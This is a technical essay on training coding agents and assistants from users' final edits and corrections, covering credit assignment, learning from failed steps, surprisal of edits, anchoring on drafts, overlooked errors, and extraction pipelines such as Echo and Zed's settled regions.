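Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and the user makes a single repair at the end. Working out which steps deserve the blame is an example of the *credit assignment* problem. The simplest form of reinforcement learning doesn't try to find them. It gives the whole run one reward, R, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{40} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

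where a_t is the agent's action at step t and h_t is everything it had seen by then. If step 23 was the only mistake and R is negative, training makes the other 39 actions less likely too. With many runs of the same task, this would tend to even out, because the sound actions would also appear in runs that earn a high reward. But a user normally does a task once, so the log contains only one run.

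The mistake often happens long before the last step preceding the repair, so a trainer who blames that step will often blame the wrong one. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied 619 failed runs by six models on long computer tasks, many of which involved several applications. In each run, annotators looked for the earliest action that turned a solvable task into a failure and that the agent never undid. These errors went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. In one run, the agent skipped seven real billing records at step 14 and made up the charges. The invented figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft of an online post. If a user corrected only the draft, the memo would still be wrong, and someone reading the log would think the agent's mistake was in how it wrote the post.

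Hu and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed on where the errors were, but they were graduate researchers who could examine the full history and the state of the machine. Automatic methods are less reliable. *FALAT* (2026) tested language models on failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Without any added method, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, identified the exact step in 38.8% of one set of runs and 18.9% of a harder set. A method that traces how later steps depend on earlier ones raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

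Part of the difficulty is that an agent's failure may not come from a single step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites several studies that make this objection. In the database example, the mistake could be writing DELETE, or not asking first whether the firm had to keep its records. Training on the first diagnosis would teach the model to write a different command, while training on the second would teach it to ask a question.

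The choice of step probably matters for training. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) compared ways of producing recovery examples for robots. A robot trained on examples that linked each failure to the decision that caused it succeeded in 15 of 30 physical trials, while one trained on fixes made where the failure became visible succeeded in 11 of 30. The difference is only four trials, but the first approach also did better in simulation.

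### When the final version is many files

In the database example, y′ is one line of SQL. For a longer task, it is the state of the whole workspace when the user has finished. In Tao and colleagues' collection of real software problems, for example, the accepted fix changes an average of 138 lines in 3.7 files.

Suppose a firm asks an agent to make its software mark accounts as deleted everywhere instead of erasing them. The agent adds a deleted_at column, changes the queries that list accounts, rewrites a nightly report and adds a test. A programmer then repairs the report. The final version combines the agent's column, queries and test with the programmer's repaired report, which works only if the new column exists. A trainer can't simply use this version as the target for a single output, because the agent has to reach it through a series of reads, edits and commands. The trainer also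 can't assume that the programmer checked the files they left unchanged.

It can even be difficult to recover the state from a log. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 11,260 recorded sessions into coding tasks with outcomes they could check, and ended up with 109. Each session needed a repository they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could observe. The filters were deliberately strict, and one removed sessions in which the user had written most of the final change. Those sessions may include some of the most informative corrections. They then judged new solutions by how the finished repository behaved, because different code can satisfy the same request.

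A trainer who keeps only the final state loses the steps that led to it. Reading files accounts for 14.7% of the tool calls in SWE-chat and searching through them for another 7.7%, and neither appears in the finished code. Missing steps like these were part of GitHub's trouble with pull requests. In the longer task, the final state wouldn't show how the agent found the nightly report or which other files it ruled out. It also wouldn't show why the programmer changed the report, even if the programmer had told the agent why.

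### What failed steps can teach

Covariate shift is a good reason to keep some of the mistakes and corrections in the training data, since a model trained only on clean work may not know how to recover from a mistake. Hu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B take over its own failed runs partway through, and it rescued 0.35% of them. Further training on clean, successful runs raised its success on fresh tasks from 9.2% to 13.8%, but the recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate by 10 points and success on fresh tasks to 24.5%. The benefit disappeared when the mistake was 20 or more steps back, around the point where the agent could no longer see the screenshot of it.

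In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for command-line agents. They let a 9-billion-parameter model fail at a task, saved the state of the machine and had a stronger model continue from there. The smaller model then trained on the successful continuations, with its failed attempt as context but no loss on the failed steps. In a second stage, it practised recovering from new failures of its own, making 16 attempts from each saved state. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. Some of this gain probably came from extra practice at such tasks. A model of the same size from the project that supplied the training tasks reached 27.2%, though not necessarily under the same test conditions.

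Even unsuccessful runs can be useful. Tao and colleagues added 4,000 runs in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug, and their smaller model's score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trained agents to analyse satellite images. Those trained on runs with mistakes and recoveries made fewer errors than those trained on flawless expert runs, and they did better still when the mistakes were masked.

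*LEAF* (2026), by contrast, reports an experiment in which adding failures did not help. The researchers trained robot models on successful and failed runs together, labelled each run with its outcome, and asked for success at test time. The robots became no better at recovering, and their overall performance fell. The total amount of training was the same as for models that saw only successes, so the failures replaced good examples, and the experiment can't show whether the failures themselves did any harm. The failures also came without demonstrations of how to correct them, unlike those in ReTerm's data.

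Failed steps can also mislead a model that only sees them in its context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) showed small language models a tool call that had just failed and its error message. The probability that they would choose the same call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, and marking it as a failure made little difference. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, but *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that errors in an agent's history are associated with lower success in advanced models too.

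The experiments support keeping a failed step as context when a good recovery follows it, and computing the loss only on the recovery, much as DAgger does. User logs contain many candidates, because agents often repair their work after the user objects. But those examples may teach the agent to recover only when somebody complains. Hu and colleagues gave the agent hints while collecting recoveries and removed them before training, so that the model would learn to notice errors unprompted. Removing the user's message could work the same way when it points out a mistake that was visible in the files. It would backfire with the audit rule, which the model can't infer without the message.

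The recipe also requires the trainer to know which steps failed. Tao and colleagues searched for error messages, which would catch the agent's query for a missing column but not the DELETE command, which would run without an error. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, only 19% of the original mistakes were slips in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click. Most of the others were errors of perception or planning that left the screen looking normal. For mistakes like these, the user's correction may be the only sign in the log that anything went wrong.

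## What the user's final version adds to the agent's attempt, and when it is wrong

A user's correction shows that something went wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that it also supplies what the agent lacked, and that it is correct because the user is responsible for the result. Their first claim is more convincing than their second.

### What a correction contains

A correction is most valuable when it supplies a fact or rule that was missing from the context, such as a firm's need to keep records for audit. But the final version usually shows only the rule's consequence. For example, an UPDATE command that keeps the records doesn't mention audits, so a model trained on it would need many such examples to learn when to keep records and when to erase them.

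Corrections often mix such facts with other changes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives an example from a Dutch hospital, where a patient with norovirus apparently asked when to send in a stool sample. The AI drafted a reply explaining that the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks and advising the patient to wait that long. The doctor saw that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which measures bowel inflammation, and told the patient to wait four weeks. The doctor also explained what might follow a high result and sympathized with the patient. The log contained all of this as one new text, so a trainer can't easily separate the fact about the test from the doctor's manner.

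In clinical notes, most corrections concern facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians at one medical centre made to AI-drafted notes. Tests and other orders accounted for 40.0% of the edits, symptoms for 30.3%, medication for 27.3%, terminology for 11.6% and style for 7.2%, and an edit could belong to several categories. One edit changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to "500 mg". The eight coders agreed only moderately about the categories, but factual edits far outnumbered stylistic ones.

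It is harder to know whether each new fact was missing from the agent's context. The clinician may have mentioned the dose during the visit and the software got it wrong, or the clinician may have taken it from the patient's record. Guo, Hu and colleagues compared drafts with final notes but did not trace where the new facts came from. Jeong and colleagues' estimate of unsupported edits suggests missing context is common.

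Comparing y with y′ also helps locate the error. The programmer kept the table name and the condition `status = 'inactive'`, which suggests the agent had found the right accounts and was wrong only about what to do with them. An expert who wrote the same UPDATE without seeing the DELETE would not indicate which parts of the DELETE were right.

A correction is also evidence that the model fails in that context, at least in the user's judgement. Much of a fixed human dataset covers things the model already does well, and training on those examples changes little.

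Finally, a programmer who deletes an autocomplete suggestion and writes nothing in its place may be showing that the tool should have suggested nothing. Dong and colleagues count this "boundary awareness" as part of the missing knowledge, and GitHub's pull requests almost never showed it. But an empty final version is ambiguous, because the programmer may have liked the suggestion and then dropped the whole feature.

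### Whether corrections hold more information

Dong and colleagues also make a quantitative claim, that a correction has "significantly higher" entropy than a standalone piece of code. They offer no measurement of it. Entropy is an average over all the texts that might have appeared, so for a single correction the relevant quantity is *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected each token is to the model:

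$$s_t = -\log_2 P_\theta(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

Suppose a final version has 40 tokens. The user kept 36 from the proposal, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The user wrote the other four, and the model gives each a probability of 0.01.

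| Tokens | Number | Probability of each | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| Changed | 4 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 26.6 |
| All | 40 | | | 32.0 |

The changed tenth of the text carries 83% of the surprisal and of the SFT loss, which is the same sum in a different unit. Its share of the effect on training is smaller. A model computes probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, and an SFT step pushes up the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.99 for each changed token and 0.1 for each unchanged one, so the four changed tokens still receive 52% of the total, though they are only a tenth of the text.

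The correction carries 32 bits, compared with only 6.1 if the user had left the proposal alone and all 40 tokens had a probability of 0.9. But an expert writing the code from scratch would choose other variable names and another layout. If each token then had a probability of 0.5, the total would be 40 bits, much of it reflecting the expert's habits rather than the model's errors. So corrections may well contain less surprisal than fresh human work, because users keep most of the model's wording. Their advantage is that it is concentrated where the user disagreed with the model.

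A bigger difficulty is that mistakes are surprising too. If the user had mistyped a column name or pasted in the wrong block, those four tokens could also have had a probability of 0.01 each, and the total would again be 32.0 bits. Surprisal measures how far an edit is from what the model expected, so a high value can come from a correction or a mistake. Dong and colleagues treat very surprising edits as likely noise and train on fewer of them. An important change can also have low surprisal. If the user inserts the word "not" where the model gave it a probability of 0.3, its surprisal is only 1.7 bits, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

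### What fine-tuning on the final version leaves out

SFT on y′ never uses the proposal. To see what this costs, suppose the model chooses among three whole commands and has one score for each:

| Command | Probability before training | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| UPDATE that sets an is_deleted flag | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| UPDATE that stamps deleted_at (the user's version) | 0.1 | +0.9 |

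Training on the user's version lowers the score of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. The flag's score falls even though the flag would have kept the records and might have suited the firm well enough. The DELETE's score falls further because the DELETE was more probable. The user's rejection of the DELETE doesn't affect the adjustment, which would be exactly the same if the agent had proposed the flag and the programmer had changed that instead.

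The model can therefore learn what the correction reveals about the error only from the content of y′, such as the deleted_at column, or from the choice of contexts, if the trainer keeps only those in which the user changed something. Dong and colleagues do not seem to select contexts this way. They train on the code that ends up at the cursor, whether the user accepted the proposal, modified it, or ignored it and typed something else. Some of their training examples are therefore ordinary typing or accepted suggestions, so their results are evidence for training on everything users end up with, including but not limited to corrections.

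To teach the model that the DELETE in particular was wrong, a trainer needs an objective that includes y, such as one based on preference pairs.

The proposal still affects SFT indirectly, because the user wrote y′ after reading it. Misra and colleagues account for this in their theory by drawing y′ from a distribution that depends on both the context and the proposal. The same user with the same request could write a different y′ after seeing a different proposal, so it is questionable to treat y′ as the ground truth for x.

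### Improvements that stop short

The premise about accountable users assumes that they care about the result, notice what is wrong with it, know how to fix it, and keep going until it is fixed. Being accountable mainly affects whether they care. It may make them check more carefully, but it doesn't give them knowledge or time.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, doubt that users will "completely rewrite the text" to reach the best possible version. They extend Shivaswamy and Joachims's approach to language models, and measure how far an edit goes with the condition

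$$R(x,y') - R(x,y) \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(R(x,y^*) - R(x,y)\big) - \xi$$

R is how good an output is by the user's own standards, and y\* is the best possible output. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, and ξ is slack for edits that fall below that share. Suppose the DELETE is worth 0, stamping the accounts is worth 1, and changing their status to 'deleted' is worth 0.6. The hurried programmer who changes the status meets the condition with α = 0.6 and no slack. If another user makes the draft worse by 0.2, meeting the condition with the same α takes slack of 0.8.

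In Tucker and colleagues' guarantee, bad edits add an error term equal to the average slack divided by α, the fraction of the possible improvement that users achieve. If users achieve 30% instead of 60%, the same slack adds twice as much error. The guarantee is more forgiving than a requirement that edits match ground truth, but it applies to learning from preferences, not to SFT.

Workarounds are harder to handle because they can look like complete solutions. Suppose a nightly report crashes whenever an account has no removal date, and a programmer in a hurry fills in a fixed date. The report runs, the tests pass, and the code may stay in place for years. In the log, the change looks like a proper repair. Dong and colleagues concede that a final version can be a developer's "temporary compromise", and they expect the problem to become critical as agents improve.

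As a remedy, they propose an automated system that would judge whether a user's final version meets the highest standards. But such a system could also judge the model's own proposals, and reinforcement learning could then use those judgments directly. The system would still need users to supply facts it lacks, such as the audit rule, but their final versions would no longer be the ground truth.

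### Errors that users overlook

People miss many of the errors in AI drafts, even in their own profession. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to the medical information service epocrates.

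A trainer would read an unedited reply as approval of the draft. Since 22% of the drafts were flawed and the physicians missed two thirds of those, about 15% of the final versions would still contain the original error. That is an improvement, but it is a long way from ground truth. (Biro and colleagues chose how many drafts to make flawed, so the 15% says nothing about real inboxes.)

Collecting several final versions of each message wouldn't necessarily help. In each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so a majority vote would have kept every error. Combining many users' versions tends to remove random slips, but not errors that most people find plausible.

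Professional translators do somewhat better. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, in which the researchers had planted 13 critical errors. Translators working without aids changed 44% of the planted errors. Half of these translators restored a missing "no" that had turned "no significant differences" into its opposite, but none of them fixed the wrong acronyms in two of the passages. When the software highlighted words that might be wrong, translators changed 60% to 63% of the planted errors. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so people may not realize how much they overlook.

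In a sample of texts from the same study, post-editing without highlights reduced the number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. The final versions were imperfect but clearly better than the proposals, which is enough for a preference pair.

Another defence is that the people in these experiments were not truly accountable for their work. Biro and colleagues' physicians had no real patients waiting for an answer, and the translators were freelancers working on texts that researchers had chosen. People with more at stake might be more careful. There is less evidence from actual use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare AI drafts that clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, so the clinicians' choices did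 reflect quality. The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as a wrong name or an incomplete answer, but slightly more of some subtle clinical errors. A missed need for urgent care, for example, was 1.1 percentage points more frequent, though with only 132 used drafts that amounts to one or two messages.

Users who are responsible for the final version also aren't all equally diligent in correcting it. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who use AI to write up their consultations. All of these doctors are responsible for their records, but about 41% said they correct nearly all of the AI's notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

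Users also sometimes "correct" things that were right. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged AI-written plans and drafts, only some of which contained errors. Some participants received one of several prompts meant to make them think harder. Those who received no prompt were the most likely to reject a sound draft. Those prompted about the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those prompted with what-if questions missed the most, although the difference was fairly small. The quality of corrections therefore depends partly on the interface, which a developer can change.

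### Anchoring on the proposal

Someone who starts from a draft tends to stay close to it, even where they would have written something better on their own. This is called *anchoring*, and research on translation offers some of the clearest measurements. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited machine translations with translations that people had written from scratch. One of his measures was variety of wording, which he calculated as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. He made six comparisons, using three datasets:

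| Kind of translation | Variety of wording compared with translation from scratch |
|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | 2.9% to 10.9% lower |
| Post-edited machine translation | 1.2% to 4.8% lower |

In every comparison, the post-edited text was more varied than the machine's output but less varied than the independent translation. Post-edits also tended to follow the source language's word order more closely than independent translations did. The comparisons are imperfect because in one dataset volunteers may have translated from scratch while professionals did the post-editing, and because the machine systems are now old.

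When users leave a model's stock phrases in place, those phrases become part of the "human" target, and SFT makes them more probable. Over several rounds of training, the model could use them more and more, even though no user asked for them. Archived human work from before the model existed doesn't have this problem.

But less varied translations aren't necessarily worse. Toral notes that earlier studies had generally found no more errors in post-edited translations than in translations from scratch, and sometimes fewer. In one of those studies, readers rated the post-edits higher for accuracy and the independent translations higher for style, and overall they chose the independent ones 63% of the time. Toral also accepts that consistency can matter more than variety in technical texts. The same is surely true of much code.

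Anchoring on wrong content is a more serious problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people who had AI suggestions often made more wrong decisions than people who worked alone. If users who edit drafts are affected in the same way, fixed data from people who never saw a draft could be more reliable than corrections when the draft is wrong. However, most of this research used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to editing.

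Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, studied a task closer to an agent's work. They asked 30 novices to write audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from AI drafts of differing quality. The novices deleted and rewrote more when the draft was poor. But the draft's wording could shape what they wrote, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

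Expertise seems to protect against anchoring. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in natural language processing as editors of specialized texts. When the draft came from eTranslation, one of the weaker systems, the translators' final versions scored fairly low, but the experts' scores did not drop. DeepL produced the highest-scoring drafts, yet the final versions based on them averaged 84.5 points out of 100, compared with 89.7 for those based on Systran's drafts.

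Users can also avoid being anchored by the draft if they ignore it. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians began 42% of their 919 replies from a blank page. Of the 529 replies that started from a draft, only 227 kept more than a tenth of its text. Replies that used little or none of the draft are less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, but they are also less useful for locating them, because almost everything differs from the draft.

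Good drafts may make the problem worse. A user will throw out a draft that is obviously bad, but will probably keep one that is fluent and mostly right, along with any error it contains. Misra and colleagues assume that a user has at least some chance of producing the best answer from any draft. That chance could be very small when the draft is convincing but wrong.

### Which kinds of work suit the premise

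The premise is strongest when something besides the user's attention catches mistakes. Code has to compile and run, so even a careless programmer has to fix certain errors, a point Dong and colleagues emphasize. Short code completions are a favourable case because the user can also read the whole suggestion at a glance. But a compiler catches only some kinds of error, and it wouldn't catch the DELETE command or the invented date in the report. The protection also weakens when an agent changes dozens of files and the programmer reads only a few, even though the programmer is just as responsible for the result.

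A compiler can't check signed documents such as medical records, as it can code, but the signer is professionally liable for them. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This strongly supports the premise, but wrongly transcribed words may be relatively easy to spot. According to the review, omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to recognize that something is missing. A final note is therefore better evidence that its contents are true than that it is complete.

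Overlooked errors in such documents can also spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that people copy and summarize signed notes, and other AI tools read them. If a later training example includes the faulty note in its context x, the error will look like an established fact, and a clinician who corrects it will seem to be contradicting the record.

For casual writing, the premise is weak because little depends on the result, nothing tests it, and much of the editing reflects personal taste. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that subjective work has no single correct answer, and suggest instead treating the user's adoption of a text as a sign of satisfaction. Taste is worth learning if the model serves one person, as in Gao and colleagues' framework. If a developer pools the edits of thousands of people, one user's preference for short emails will partly cancel another's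 for long ones, and the model may end up with a style that suits neither. Even for a single user, a final version may be a poor guide to taste, because people often send messages they consider merely good enough.

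## How final versions are extracted from logs

An editor's log doesn't mark where a correction begins or ends. Anyone training on final versions has to work out which later text belongs to which request, and when the user had finished editing it. Dong and colleagues built a pipeline, Echo, that does this for the code-completion feature of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant. More than 10,000 developers used CodeBuddy each day, averaging 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. The main training set had 50,000 samples, less than 2% of one day's requests, so Echo can discard almost all of the data, which makes its rules for what to keep very important.

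### Two anchors and a gap

A completion request contains the code before the cursor (the prefix) and the code after it (the suffix), and the model has to supply what goes between them. Suppose a programmer has written this Python function, with the cursor on the empty line:

```python
def remove_inactive(db):
    ▮
    db.commit()
```

The tool suggests a line that runs the DELETE command. The programmer ignores it, types three other lines, and then opens another file:

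```python
def remove_inactive(db):
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now() WHERE status = 'inactive'")
    log.info("Inactive accounts marked as deleted")
    send_mail("j.smith@firm.example", "Cleanup finished")
    db.commit()
```

Echo uses the prefix and suffix from the moment of the request as fixed anchors. In this example, they are the line that starts with `def` and the line `db.commit()`. Echo treats the text between the anchors as work in progress while both remain in the file and the cursor stays between them. It stops tracking the text when the user changes or deletes an anchor, or moves to another file. The text between the anchors at that point becomes the raw final version, which is three lines long here.

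The editor keeps sending new requests as the user types, and each has its own anchors. Once the programmer has typed `db.execute("UPD`, the next request's prefix includes those characters, and its final version starts with `ATE users`. One correction can therefore produce many samples, but only the earliest require the model to choose between erasing the accounts and keeping them, because in the later ones the programmer has already typed part of the command and the model only has to finish it.

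The gap also contains only what the user inserts. If the right fix had been to delete `db.commit()` or give the function another argument, Echo would have treated that change as the end of the work rather than as part of the correction.

Dong and colleagues assume that a user who breaks an anchor or changes files has finished with that piece of code. But programmers also open other files to look something up, or write several files before running any of them. If a test then fails and the programmer comes back to fix the line, the sample already contains the faulty version. Dong and colleagues call the extracted text the "Commit State", but their stopping rule doesn't require the user to commit the code or even run it. This weakens the argument that code makes good training data because it has to compile and run.

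### Cutting and checking the text

The three lines are more than the tool should have suggested at once. A large language model, which Dong and colleagues call the teacher, cuts them to the next logical unit, short enough for a user to check in seconds. Here it would probably keep only the line with the UPDATE command.

Dong and colleagues say the teacher doesn't alter the logic the user approved, but they also ask it to make the code readable, and a diagram of the pipeline labels the step "rewriting". Removing lines without rewriting any can also change what code does. If the user had kept the DELETE and added a line that cancels it for audited firms, cutting could have left the DELETE in and removed that line.

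Next, a language model judges whether the context called for code or for leaving the gap empty, and Echo discards the sample if the gap doesn't match that judgment. The UPDATE line passes because an empty function body plainly needs code. The check removes accidents, such as a gap that stayed empty because a colleague interrupted the programmer. It also removes cases where the user had information that the model lacked. For example, a programmer might leave the line blank because a nightly job already handles inactive accounts, and Echo would discard that sample. Dong and colleagues count knowing when to write nothing as part of the "missing knowledge" that users supply, but this check keeps an empty gap only if another model could have predicted it.

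The verifier also rejects code with syntax errors or inconsistent variables, and checks for passwords, malicious patterns and personal data. If the teacher had kept the third line of the example, the verifier should have rejected the sample because it contained an email address. The DELETE command would pass all of these checks because it is valid code in a place where code belongs.

### Choosing the mixture

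Dong and colleagues then adjust the share of each kind of sample, using offline benchmarks and live comparisons between versions of the model. At 50,000 samples, the best ratio was one empty sample to ten non-empty ones, or about 4,500 to 45,500. Cases where users need no suggestion are more common than this ratio implies, but a model trained on too many empty samples made too few suggestions. For larger datasets, they recommend a smaller share of empty samples, because making no suggestion is a simple pattern that the model learns quickly.

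They also reduce the number of very short completions, such as closing brackets, which the model already gets right, and very long ones, which are rare and more likely to contain invented code. They add more medium-length completions, which they expect to contain most of the missing knowledge. The UPDATE line would presumably count as medium, though they don't say where the boundaries are.

The last adjustment uses *perplexity*, which turns the average surprisal per token back into a number of equally likely choices:

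$$\text{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t}$$

T is the number of tokens, and s_t is the surprisal of token t in bits. Echo includes fewer high-perplexity edits because they often come from unusual behaviour, such as pasting in a large block of code.

Since perplexity is an average, a small correction within a long familiar passage hardly raises it. The earlier 40-token surprisal example had four unexpected tokens and 32 bits in total, for a perplexity of only 1.7. If the same four tokens were in an eight-token completion, the perplexity would be about 10.5, slightly higher than the 10 for a pasted block in which every token had a probability of 0.1. A limit strict enough to exclude the pasted block would therefore also exclude the short correction, and the teacher's cuts make many of the samples short. Dong and colleagues report that acceptance rose as they refined the whole pipeline,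 but they don't give results for individual steps, so it's hard to tell whether the perplexity filter removes more noise than knowledge.

### Accepted suggestions among the corrections

Echo's samples mix three kinds of target:

| What the user does | Text in the gap | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the DELETE and leaves it | DELETE | An earlier model's output |
| Accepts the DELETE, then changes it | UPDATE | A correction |
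| Ignores the DELETE and types something else | UPDATE | Hand-written code |

The extraction steps don't use the AI's proposal, so they would work equally well on a recording of someone typing without an AI tool. Dong and colleagues also count the third case, in which a programmer keeps typing past a suggestion, as refinement, but the programmer may not have read the suggestion.

The paper doesn't report how many samples belong to each case. AI-generated code made up 35% to 38% of the code in users' sessions during the trial, so if the samples resembled the sessions, over a third of the target text would be model output. The real share could be lower, because accepted suggestions are probably often short and obvious, and Echo removes many such samples.

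Training a model on its own output doesn't necessarily change it much. Suppose again that the model gives the DELETE a probability of 0.6, an UPDATE that sets a flag 0.3, and an UPDATE that stamps the date 0.1. If the model samples its proposals from these probabilities and a trainer uses every one as an SFT target, the DELETE's score gets a push of +0.4 in 60% of cases and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to zero.

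Acceptance makes a difference because it selects among the proposals. If p is a command's probability, a is the share of its appearances that users accept, and ā is the acceptance rate over all proposals, then training only on accepted proposals gives an average push per proposal of

$$p\,(a - \bar{a})$$

Suppose users accept the DELETE half the time and always accept the other two commands. Then ā is 0.7, and the DELETE's average push is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.12. The DELETE becomes less likely even though the trainer never used a rejection. Reinforcement learning would move the model in the same direction if each accepted proposal earned a reward of 1 and every other proposal earned 0.

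The result depends on the tool drawing its proposals at random. A tool that always shows its most probable completion would show only the DELETE. Training on the accepted half would then make the DELETE even more probable and the two UPDATEs less probable, although no user had compared them with the DELETE. This problem affects Echo less because it also trains on what users write when they reject a suggestion. If half of the users keep the DELETE and the other half write an UPDATE, the DELETE's average push is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1.

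Chance also matters when the process runs for several rounds. A completion with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 100 proposals. If it doesn't appear, training can only lower its probability, making it even less likely to appear in the next round. Dong and colleagues warn that ungrounded training of this kind can cause "model collapse", citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024). In those experiments, each model was trained on text generated by the previous one, and rare content disappeared first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage.

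Echo's situation is milder than the worst of these experiments because its data include plenty of hand-written code, the contexts come from new work, and users have at least glanced at the model output they accept. Still, selection doesn't guarantee a benefit. Lauffer and colleagues' larger model got worse when it trained only on its own runs that had passed automatic tests. Accepted suggestions also contain errors that users overlooked, and training on them makes the model more likely to repeat those errors. A trainer who wanted only corrections could drop the samples in which the final version matches the proposal. This would discard much of the evidence about what the model already does well, so some of these samples may be worth keeping to stop the model from changing things that work.

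### Zed's settled regions

Kunkle (2026), who leads edit prediction at Zed, described a different way to use final versions. The talk, *How We Built Zeta2*, took place in spring 2026, shortly after Zed released the model. Zed trained Zeta2 on a stronger model's predictions, after checking them automatically for faults such as undoing what the programmer had just typed. When a prediction failed a check, Zed sent it to another strong model with a description of the fault and asked for a repair.

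Kunkle said that Zed was also trying out what it calls *settled data*. The editor monitors the region of code that the model was allowed to change, and saves its text once the user has made no edits there for ten seconds. Kunkle and Brunsfeld added a time limit in *ep*, a change to Zed's source code. If edits to the region continue for five minutes without a ten-second gap, the editor stops monitoring it and saves nothing, so long work on a difficult piece of code may leave no record.

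Ten seconds is also a short time for a user to think. In the log of the database task, the programmer typed half of an UPDATE, undid it, and then did nothing for eleven minutes. If the DELETE was in the file during that time, Zed's rule would save it as the settled text and miss the real correction at 10:17. Echo would miss it too, because the programmer's next action was to fix a spelling mistake in an unrelated query. That would change an anchor if the query was in the same file and end the watch if it was in another. A listener at the talk asked about using Git commits as a signal, and Kunkle replied that Zed could look at them but didn't. A commit would be better evidence that the user was satisfied, but there would be more time for unrelated changes to build up in the region first.

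Kunkle described the settled text as "very noisy", because the user may have changed their mind or had an agent rewrite the whole region. To filter it, Zed can generate several predictions from the original context and compare each with the settled text by *Levenshtein distance*, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Ten predictions from the stronger model for each of 100,000 examples would take a million requests, which Kunkle called "prohibitively expensive". Zed's own small model costs almost nothing to run and had become nearly as good, so the team could take about 50 samples from it instead.

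The distance from the settled text to the closest sample determines what happens to the example:

- If even the closest sample is far away, Zed treats the settled text as noise or a change of intent and drops it.
- If a sample is very close, the edit was obvious and has little to teach. Kunkle's illustration is a function that adds two numbers, where the user has typed `a +` and the model only has to supply `b`.
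- If the closest sample is almost right, the example is worth training on.

Even then, Zed generally doesn't train on the user's text. The target is the generated prediction that came closest to it.

Zed doesn't appear to have published a result from this experiment. In May 2026, it announced the next version, Zeta2.1. The main gain was faster responses from shorter outputs, which Zed attributed to a new prompt format. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose by 0.51%, and explicit rejections fell by 4.10%. The announcement says that the model learned from data users had opted in to share, but doesn't mention settled regions. At the start of December, Zed's product page, *Edit Prediction*, still described training on examples from commits and a larger teacher model. That page may be out of date, because Zed had reported in April that it used commits only for evaluation.

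### Final version as target or as filter

To see how the two methods differ, suppose the UPDATE with `deleted_at` is the settled text in the function above, and that none of the 50 samples mentions that column. Most of the samples are the DELETE, but some set a flag instead:

```
UPDATE users SET is_deleted = true WHERE status = 'inactive'
```

This command is 11 characters away from the user's, while the DELETE is about 30 away. If a distance of 11 characters counts as almost right, the command with the flag becomes the target. The model then learns to keep the records, which is most of the correction's value, but it also learns to use a column that may not exist. Echo would train on the user's own command, which has the right column.

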